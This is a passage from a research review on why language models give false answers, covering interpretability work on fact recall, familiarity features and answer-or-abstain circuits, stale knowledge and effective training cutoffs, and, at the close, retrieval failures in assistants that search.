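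They also looked at what the activations contained. One can put an activation from the middle of the network through the conversion that the model normally applies only at the end, and see which words score highest. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. In GPT-J, the activation for "Joe Montana" gave words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has roughly three steps:

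1. The early layers enrich the subject. Their feed-forward networks add many of its attributes to the activation of the last token in its name.
2. Attention carries information to the last token of the sentence, first about the relation and then about the subject.
3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the relation calls for.

The last two steps overlap because the heads that read the subject often extract the attribute at the same time. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

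*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied only correct answers, but it describes attention heads that can also promote wrong ones. These heads respond to the relation in a sentence and largely ignore the subject. Given a sentence about which sport someone plays, such a head would raise the scores of many sports, whoever the person is. A model with no information about the person would still have plausible answers to guess from. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

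### Errors at the first step or the last

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use this account to identify which step had failed when a model made an error. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, they gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. They called a mistake an *enrichment* error if the true answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer. If it did rank there, they called the mistake an *extraction* error, because the right answer had been available and the upper layers had failed to select it.

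Extraction errors made up 78% of the mistakes in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. To check that extraction and enrichment errors had different causes, the researchers added random noise to the subject's name until the model, by chance, preferred the right answer. They then swapped individual internal outputs between the runs with and without noise. The early feed-forward networks had the largest effect on enrichment errors, and the upper attention heads on extraction errors.

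The 1% rule is too generous to establish that an extraction error is a failure to recall a fact the weights held. For Llama-2, the top 1% is 320 tokens. Suppose a model has never read about the Hestvik Line, but the name looks Norwegian and the early layers raise the scores of Norwegian towns. Ålesund could easily be among the top 320, and the rule would then count "Bergen" as an extraction error. The rule may also miss a fact that is there because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the logit lens only approximates what early layers contain.

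The researchers also measured how strongly the model's input representations linked each subject to the true answer and to the wrong one. The link to the wrong answer was stronger for both types of error, and both links were about twice as strong for extraction errors as for enrichment errors. A model may therefore go wrong because it has learned a lot about a subject. The results on confidence are less clear, because the paper reports that models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but its figures for entropy, which rises with uncertainty, are slightly lower for those errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

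Strong associations can also make a model misread its prompt, which is a different error from failing to recall a fact. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) followed the word "bank" through a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompt mentioned a river, but over successive layers the activation moved from words about rivers to words about finance, and the model answered in the financial sense.

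### How a model registers a familiar name

Many invented answers concern people or things that the training text hardly mentions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a sign inside the model that a name is unfamiliar. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it.

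The names belonged to basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. For each of these two comparisons, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers.

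These labels depend on how well the model answered, so a lucky guess could make an unfamiliar name look known. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the unfamiliarity features were active more often on these titles and the familiarity features less often.

The features also affect behaviour. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unfamiliarity feature to its activations made it refuse almost all of them. Editing the weights so that no component could add that feature made refusals much rarer. Adding the familiarity feature slightly reduced refusals. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the familiarity feature was added. The unfamiliarity feature also reduced extraction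 heads' attention to the name, which interferes with the last steps of recall.

The effects were weaker in the two larger models, which had 8 and 9 billion parameters. The interventions were also about twice the size of the activations they modified. They show that the features can control refusal, but ordinary variation in the features may affect it less.

### A default against answering, and a misfire

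*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it could find no record of such a person. They traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the model declines by default in a conversation. Another group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthens this default.

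When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, or in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical".

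The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer.

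This explains why the model answered, but not why it gave that particular title. The researchers call the title a reasonable guess, since both Karpathy and the paper are associated with deep learning, and a guess would be a fabrication. But if a web page in the training data had wrongly listed Karpathy as an author, the error would be inherited, and the same familiarity features would probably have been active. The experiment also doesn't establish that the model lacked a correct answer, because Karpathy has written other papers and the weights may well have contained some of their titles.

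The account of the mechanism is incomplete too. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to use strong interventions to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. According to a later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the original method left out the computations that determine which tokens each attention head attends to. These computations are central to recall because they determine which information reaches the last token.

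A small replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in a Gemma model without conversational training. This is unsurprising because Anthropic attributes default refusal to that training. More surprisingly, removing 106 features shared by three familiar names had less effect than removing 535 random ones. The mechanism may be less compact in that model, or the method may have split it into too many pieces.

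### Errors that look like recall

The Karpathy example suggests that errors about familiar subjects may be hard to detect from inside the network. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025, since revised). They argue that a model's internal states reflect whether it is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, but reveal little about whether the answer is true.

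The paper's example is Barack Obama, whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. A model that relies on this association may correctly place him in Chicago in one sentence and wrongly say he was born there in another (he was born in Honolulu). The paper treats the statement that Obama studied in Chicago as a correct completion, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The example itself therefore shows how easily a strong association can be mistaken for a fact. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, an answer that depends little on her name.

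The experiment covered four other relations: a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database, and put them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then sorted the wrong answers in three steps:

1. Record the probabilities P that the model gives to each possible next token.
2. Block attention from later tokens to the subject's name, and record the new probabilities Q.
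3. Measure the difference between P and Q, and compare it with the average difference for correct answers.

If the difference was above that average, they called the error *associated*, because the answer depended heavily on the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both sets of probabilities with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

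The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose a model gives probability to only two cities, Chicago and Honolulu. If blocking attention to "Barack Obama" reduces the probability of Chicago from 80% to 20%, the divergence is 0.28.

LLaMA answered 3,506 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral, the share was 14%. These shares depend on which people are chosen as subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most page views, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Users tend to ask about well-known subjects, so associated errors may be more common in practice than in the full set.

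Next, Cheang and colleagues tested how well several signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on the activations or attention weights from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. They also tried the probability the model gave its answer and the subject's page views, neither of which needs training. The scores below are for LLaMA. *AUROC* is the chance that a signal rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

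| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Agreement among LLaMA's five answers to each question showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84. In Mistral, the five signals scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on associated errors and between 0.81 and 0.92 on unassociated ones. *HACK* found that models can be confidently wrong, which is consistent with the failure of answer probability.

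The researchers also trained LLaMA to refuse. In one version, they trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had drawn unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had drawn unassociated errors. It refused 28% of questions that had drawn associated errors, no better than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

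### What the labelling builds in

Part of this evidence is circular. Cheang and colleagues show that attention from the subject has much less effect on unassociated errors than on associated errors and correct answers. But they used the same attention test to separate the two kinds of error, and they acknowledge that the result follows from those labels.

In two other experiments, they corrupted the activations of the subject and of the last token, and they consider these experiments independent of the one that blocked attention. Both strongly affected associated errors. But the subject's information can reach the last token only through attention, so corrupting the subject should matter most in the cases where blocking attention does. At least the first experiment is therefore only partly independent.

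The high scores for unassociated errors are also less impressive than they look. All questions about fathers have the same wording except for the name, and the labelling method selected errors where the answer hardly depends on the name. The last token's activation should therefore be much the same from one question to the next, which makes it easy for a probe to recognise.

The low scores for associated errors are more informative. By definition, these errors depend on the subject, as correct answers do, but they could still have differed from correct answers in some other detectable way. Probes trained on 1,000 examples of each scored at most 0.69, which is clearly better than chance but far too low for reliable detection. A different kind of probe might do better, and the results cover only short factual questions.

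The division also depends on the threshold, which is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must therefore fall below it. A wrong answer just below the threshold counts as unassociated, even though it depends on the subject as much as many correct answers do. The two groups are better understood as the ends of a scale than as separate kinds.

### Inherited and stale statements

Cheang and colleagues attribute associated errors to misleading links between a subject and an answer, but a model can also learn a false link directly from a false statement. Inherited errors and stale knowledge should then look like ordinary recall. If recall works as described above, the attention test should give the following results.

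| Kind of error | Expected label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication about an unfamiliar subject | Unassociated | The weights contain little about the subject, so the answer depends mainly on the relation. |
| Fabrication about a familiar subject | Associated | Something true about the subject suggests a false answer, as with Obama and Chicago. |
| Inherited error | Associated | Learning a false statement links the subject to the answer, as learning a true one would. |
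| Stale knowledge | Associated | The model learned the link while it was true. |

There is a near-proof that probes cannot detect stale knowledge. Suppose a model correctly answers that the Hestvik Line has its head office in Bergen, and the company moves to Ålesund the next day. The answer is now false, but the weights and the question are the same, so the activations are too. A probe that reads only activations therefore cannot detect the move. At best it could learn that some kinds of fact change often, and mark answers about head offices as riskier than answers about birthplaces.

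New names are different, as the test on recently released songs showed. The name of a company founded after the training cutoff would probably activate the features for unfamiliar names. If an existing company moved after the cutoff, its name would still be familiar, and nothing would keep the model from giving the old address.

The argument is weaker for inherited errors. Training text that repeats a popular misconception often also contains corrections of it, so a model might represent the misconception differently from an undisputed fact. The model would have no such basis for distinguishing a mistake that appears on a few obscure pages and is never corrected.

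None of these studies tests the prediction directly, because none sorts errors by whether they appeared in the training text. Cheang and colleagues' questions about spouses could have produced stale answers, since people divorce and remarry, but the paper does not separate these from other errors. The forum replication has one suggestive example. Gemma 2 2B continued an Arabic sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Dubai", at a probability of 31.9%. Transferring the features specific to the tower to a made-up one raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. In English, transferring Michael Jordan's features to Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. The false answer about the tower thus behaved like a recalled fact, but this is a single case, and the post does not establish that the claim was in the model's training text.

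Researchers could plant facts in a model to test whether a probe can distinguish inherited errors from correct recall. They could train the model on 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones about real but obscure people, with the same number of documents for each, and then train a probe to separate the model's true answers from its false ones. If the probe did no better than chance on people not used to train it, that method could not distinguish inherited errors from correct recall. The people would have to be real, because the weights would contain no other information about invented people for a false statement to conflict with.

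### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Anthropic's study described the decision to answer in one model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a paper from September 2026, examined it in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote the first token of its response. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and all the rest. The *commit-abstain margin* is

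Δ = (highest logit among the other tokens) − (highest logit among the abstention tokens)

If the margin Δ is zero or more, the model favours an answer. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, the most likely answer token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely abstention token. Across all models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

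The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked one of the documents needed to work it out. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and collection. Yet on average it still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with 11% for the best model and 41% for the worst.

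To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward network. An algorithm set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing either all gates open or all gates shut. Most gates moved the way they were pushed. Those that stayed open when pushed shut belonged to components that promote answering, and those that stayed shut when pushed open belonged to components that promote abstention. Together these components form the circuit, typically about 5% of those in a model.

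The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention mostly come later and are often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up. When the researchers moderately strengthened the abstention components, the models answered about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but they also declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Even with extreme strengthening, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

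The components' behaviour is somewhat more complex than their labels suggest. Removing the ones that promote answering changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

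The researchers describe the problem as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model has a signal that the question is unanswerable and answers anyway. Their evidence for the signal is that the margin differs between the two sets of questions, but the wording could also cause this difference, since questions about the distant future, for example, may look unlike other questions. They partly address this by training a small classifier on the circuit's activity. It made better decisions than the margin's sign did, including for two collections that it had not seen in training.

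This work also leaves out most of the errors that need sorting because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it covers only unanswerable questions. The location of the Hestvik Line's head office has an answer, so a model that wrongly says "Bergen" may have had no reason to abstain. The circuit helps explain why a model answers without a basis, but not where the content of the answer came from.

### What probes and interventions can establish

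A probe can show that activations contain information correlated with a label, but not what the information represents or whether the model uses it. If most errors in a probe's training set concern obscure people, the probe can succeed by detecting obscurity. Cheang and colleagues' results illustrate the risk, since page views alone, which require no access to the network, scored 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, a single feature separated a small Gemma model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. It might therefore activate on an uncertain guess but not on a well-learned misconception.

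Interventions provide stronger evidence because they show that changing a component changes the output, but the results depend on the strength of the intervention. In the forum replication, transferring Jordan's features to Batkin at double strength made "basketball" the most likely answer. At five times the normal strength, the intervention disrupted the model instead of steering it. The probability of "basketball" fell below its starting value, and "course" became the most likely word. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found that "Basketball" is supported both by features specific to Jordan and by a general tendency to name a sport when the question mentions one. Blocking one of these routes might leave the answer unchanged even though the route contributed to it.

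For a given wrong answer, the most useful result is a clear sign that the subject had little effect on it. If blocking attention to the name leaves the answer unchanged and the features for unfamiliar names are active, the answer was probably a guess, and the error is likely a fabrication. If the answer depends heavily on the subject, it could be a fabrication, an inherited error or stale knowledge, and deciding between them requires evidence from outside the network. These tests also cannot show that the right answer was missing from the weights. Prompts that restore a fact's original context are a better test of that.

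Most of these findings come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Some findings appear to hold in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues found similar circuits in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and within a model family, the margin generally separated the two kinds of question better in the larger model. Other findings weaken as models grow, including the steering effects that Ferrando and colleagues measured and, it seems, the independence of relation heads from the subject. When a model uses thinking, a measurement taken just before the first token may miss much of what determines the answer.

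The mix of errors probably changes as well. Most of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were about people on whom it had little information, and these were the easy ones to detect. GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, and models like it probably lack information on far fewer subjects. A larger share of their errors may therefore be of the associated kind, which probes detect poorly. This is an inference from two different sets of questions. Testing it would require running the attention test on a model like GPT-5, whose weights outside researchers do not have.

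## Dated questions and the identification of stale knowledge

Stale knowledge seems to be the easiest origin to identify, because public records often show who held an office or owned a company on a given date. An investigator can use these records to check whether a false answer was once true, without needing the model's weights or training text. The check is simplest when the model answers from its weights alone, since an assistant that searches may also give outdated information from an old page. Even then, a false answer that was once true may not have come from stale knowledge.

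### The test applied to one office

In one example from Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Llama-2-7B-Chat answers "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. An investigator could test this answer in four steps:

1. Find the correct answer for the date in the question. Josh Shapiro was governor in 2024.
2. Compare the model's answer with a dated list of everyone who has held the post. Tom Wolf was governor from January 2015 to January 2023, so the answer matches.
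3. Compare the end of that term with the end of the model's knowledge. Elbadry and colleagues use a cutoff of September 2022 for this model, four months before Wolf left.
4. Look for other explanations of the match.

The first three steps make a strong case for stale knowledge, because Wolf was still governor at the cutoff. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left in December 2020, so the training text very probably named his successors too. That answer may also come from text that was true when written, but the cutoff doesn't explain why the model gave the older name.

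### Other explanations for an old answer

An answer that used to be true may be an inherited error rather than stale knowledge. Suppose a model with a cutoff in December 2023 says that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, after learning this from a directory whose editors wrongly listed him in a new edition that June, five months after he left office. The error is inherited because the claim was already false when the editors wrote it. An investigator can't tell this from a list of governors and needs to know when the source was written.

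A guess can also match an answer that used to be true, especially if there are few possible answers. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that the US Federal Reserve left its target interest rate unchanged in 78% of the months they studied. A model that always guesses "unchanged" will therefore often give an answer that was true the month before.

When a fact has changed, models often give an answer that was never true. Elbadry and colleagues put 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Where the correct answer had changed since the cutoff, between 52% and 86% of the wrong answers they classified matched no one recorded as ever holding the role. Some of these may reflect gaps in the records or names that the matching software missed, but a change in the fact is clearly not enough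 to show that a wrong answer comes from stale knowledge.

A model may have learned the newer fact and still give the older one. On questions whose answers had not changed since the cutoff, Gemma-2-9B named the right person or organisation 763 times, and 545 times it named one whose term had ended before the cutoff. In those 545 cases, the model may never have learned the newer name, or it may have failed to recall it. Rewording the question or restoring the original context can help distinguish these cases.

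### "Dated Data" and effective cutoffs

The third step of the test requires a date for the end of the model's knowledge, and the one that a developer declares may not fit every topic. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They estimate it from *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

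perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 on that text, and one that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives its tokens, so the version of a text that appeared most often in training should have the lowest perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff.

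For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the method correctly gave March 2020. The training text of another model, RedPajama, included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. By searching the training text, the researchers found two reasons for such gaps:

- New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Common Crawl's 2023 collection, for example, has copies of Wikipedia pages in versions going back to 2016.
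- The software that removes duplicates misses many copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023. A model's effective cutoff depends on how many copies of each version are in its training text, as well as on the date of the latest version. A comparison of two sets of Pythia models supports this. The Pile deliberately repeats its Wikipedia copy three times, and models trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

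A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 won't necessarily name the governor of 2019, because most of a page stays the same when a governor leaves office. Estimating the cutoff requires token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared these estimates with when the training text actually ended for 13 models without post-training, and found an average difference of 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexity method gave May 2019, although the training text ran to December 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the difference as error, but Cheng and colleagues were estimating which Wikipedia version a model matches, not when its training text ended. The Wikipedia versions stop in April 2023, so the method could not have given a later date.

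Their own method uses verb tense to estimate when a model's training text ends. They give the model the words "In 2019 there", vary the year, and find the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" have a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". The estimates were off by 0.85 years on average. This method estimates the date better, but it does not show which version of a fact the model will give.

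### Measured cutoffs in newer models

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff by asking about facts from successive months and looking for a drop in accuracy. This method works on commercial models, and three recent question sets use it.

For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713. Qian and colleagues used 2,226 US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. *FinCutBench* has the most current results. For it, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and US financial information from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level, and they report the first month at the low level.

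| Model | Declared cutoff | Measured date | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Financial information |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Financial information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Financial information |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Financial information |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | US financial figures |
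| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | US financial figures |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | News |

Most of the measured dates are close to the declared ones, but they only show how recent a model's knowledge gets. They don't show which version of a fact the model tends to give, so current models could still have the gaps of several years that *Dated Data* reports.

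A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different topics. Llama 3.3's accuracy on financial figures fell to chance more than two years before its knowledge of news events appears to have ended. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the measured cutoff is March 2026 for market movements, June for industries, and August for economic policy and public affairs. Google gives an earlier cutoff of January 2025 for some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's subjects.

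The data for different stages of training can also end at different dates. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the pretraining text of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. The review found no declared cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

A model's knowledge can be weaker for recent material, even when that material dates from well before its training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive releases of software libraries. The more recent the release, the lower the models scored on commands that had changed, while their scores on unchanged commands from the same releases stayed level. The decline appeared even in models whose cutoff came after every release tested. The paper attributes it to programmers having written less code with the newer versions by the time of training.

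These differences can change a diagnosis. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol still names the old one. The model could not have learned of the change if its declared cutoff is correct, but it may have if the measured date is correct, in which case the error could be either stale knowledge or a recall failure.

### Whether stating the date helps

If a model has learned that both Wolf and Shapiro have been governor of Pennsylvania, a question without a date leaves it unclear which answer the user wants. *Set the Clock* (2024) proposes adding "as of year y, the answer is" to the question, along with a few example questions answered for that year. If the model then changes its answer from "Wolf" to "Shapiro", the newer fact was probably already in its weights.

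A model can also be wrong because it gives a newer answer than the question calls for. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking what year organisers had scheduled the Tokyo Olympics for, as of 2019. The answer is 2020, but a model may say 2021, the year set after the postponement.

Later experiments suggest that stating a date can have a superficial effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models what year it was, using 351 different years. The models gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases when asked for the current one, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. The researchers also tried to infer the current year from models' answers to two sets of factual questions, but neither set gave a clear result.

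Qian and colleagues told models to answer as of a past date. Each question asked for a figure from the following month, and each answer option paired a value with a claim to know the outcome or to be predicting it. The instruction reduced GPT-5's claims to know from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so it was still picking the true figures and labelling them predictions.

Neither experiment asked models to choose between a former office-holder and the current one, so the results do not measure how often stating a date corrects a stale answer. They do give reason to doubt that a stated date reliably elicits the latest fact.

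### Changed facts and new events

Some questions about the period after the cutoff have no earlier answer. *LLMLagBench*, for example, asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). A model whose training text ended before then has no stale answer to recall. The honest response is "I don't know" and a made-up name is a fabrication, so such questions can also be used to measure honesty.

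Pęzik and colleagues told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions from the period after the last drop in its accuracy. Gemma 3 27B declined 46%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and Gemma 3 4B 13%. GPT-OSS-120B scored an average of 0.19 out of 2 on questions from this period, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

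High refusal rates can also make a cutoff look earlier than it is. Post-training may teach a model to decline questions about events after its declared cutoff even if its training text covered some of them.

### Components for time-specific facts

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for parts of a network that link a fact to a year. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" and identified the components that mattered for the answer. In each of three small models, they found one or two attention heads, which they call *temporal heads*, that mattered for dated facts but not for unchanging ones, such as what colour a fruit is inside.

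Disabling these heads in Llama 2 reduced the average probability of the right answer to dated questions from 29.7% to 25.6%, but hardly affected it for questions about unchanging facts (61.8% to 61.7%). In Phi-3-mini, the probability for dated questions fell further, from 35.4% to 26.0%. Without the heads, Llama 2 often favoured the president from a different year.

The heads therefore help a model use a year stated in the prompt. Most of the probability remained without them, so other components must contribute too. The experiments do not show what determines whether a model gives an old or a new answer when the question states no year.

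### Predicting change from inside the network

Elbadry and colleagues trained probes on the activations of six models to predict which facts had changed since the cutoff. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts not used to train them. Because a change in the world after a model's training cannot alter its activations, the probes must rely on clues that were available before the change. A sudden resignation would leave no such clue, but Wolf could not run for a third consecutive term, so a model could already learn from text written before September 2022 that Pennsylvania would soon have a new governor.

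How often a fact changes helps predict whether a model's knowledge of it is stale. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed predicting how long a fact would stay true. Elbadry and colleagues later tested a formula based only on how often a post had changed hands and the time since the cutoff. It scored 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probes on the same questions, so the activations contain useful information beyond these two factors.

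They also compared models with different cutoffs on facts that changed between those cutoffs. The probe for the earlier model gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases, which they take as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. However, one comparison used 985 questions, more than the test set contained, since it was only a fifth of the data. Unless they used probes trained on other facts for this comparison, the probes had already been trained on many of the labels.

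A second type of probe comes closer to sorting errors by origin. It separates outdated answers, which name someone who left office before the cutoff, from wrong answers that match nobody in the records, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. The lowest score, for Qwen 2.5, is also the least certain because that model gave only 18 outdated answers. Confidence is a poor substitute for the probe, since 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. But the probe's training left out cases like Wolf, where the person named was still in office at the cutoff.

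No published test appears to separate stale knowledge from inherited error inside the network. The scheme of Elbadry and colleagues can put inherited errors in the same class as fabrications. Llama-2 named Bilić as the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, and they counted this as a confabulation because their records do not list Bilić. If a website in the training text had made the same mistake, the error would be inherited, but they would still count it as a confabulation.

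A probe may be unable to tell stale knowledge from inherited error in some cases. The sentence "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true in 2021 and false in June 2023, but training on it has the same effect on the weights no matter when someone wrote it. A probe could distinguish the two cases only if the surrounding text left other traces, such as a date or a mention of Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro. If the model's training data is published, an investigator can instead search it for pages that name Wolf as governor and check when they were written. If all of them date from before January 2023, the error is probably stale knowledge. If all of them are later, it is probably inherited.

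## Varying the supplied documents to locate retrieval failures

An assistant that searches the web can name a former governor as the current one because it found an old page, even if its weights hold the right name. Such errors are easier to test than errors from training text, because an investigator who can see and edit the retrieved documents can swap one for another and ask again within seconds. The same test on training text would require training a new model.

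### Four points of failure

Suppose the Hestvik Line moved its head office from Bergen to Ålesund last year, but an assistant with search still says it is in Bergen. The answer could have gone wrong at any of four points.

| Failure | How it produces "Bergen" | Change to make | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or outdated source | The search returns a ferry directory with the old address. | Correct the address in the directory. | The answer becomes "Ålesund". |
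| Missed document | The company's own page has the new address, but the search doesn't return it. | Add the company's page to the results. | The answer becomes "Ålesund". |
| Ignored document | The search returns a page about the move from Bergen to Ålesund, but the model answers from its weights. | Change "Bergen" on the page to "Molde". | The answer stays "Bergen". |
| Misread document | The search returns the same page, and the model picks the wrong town from it. | Change "Bergen" on the page to "Molde". | The answer becomes "Molde". |

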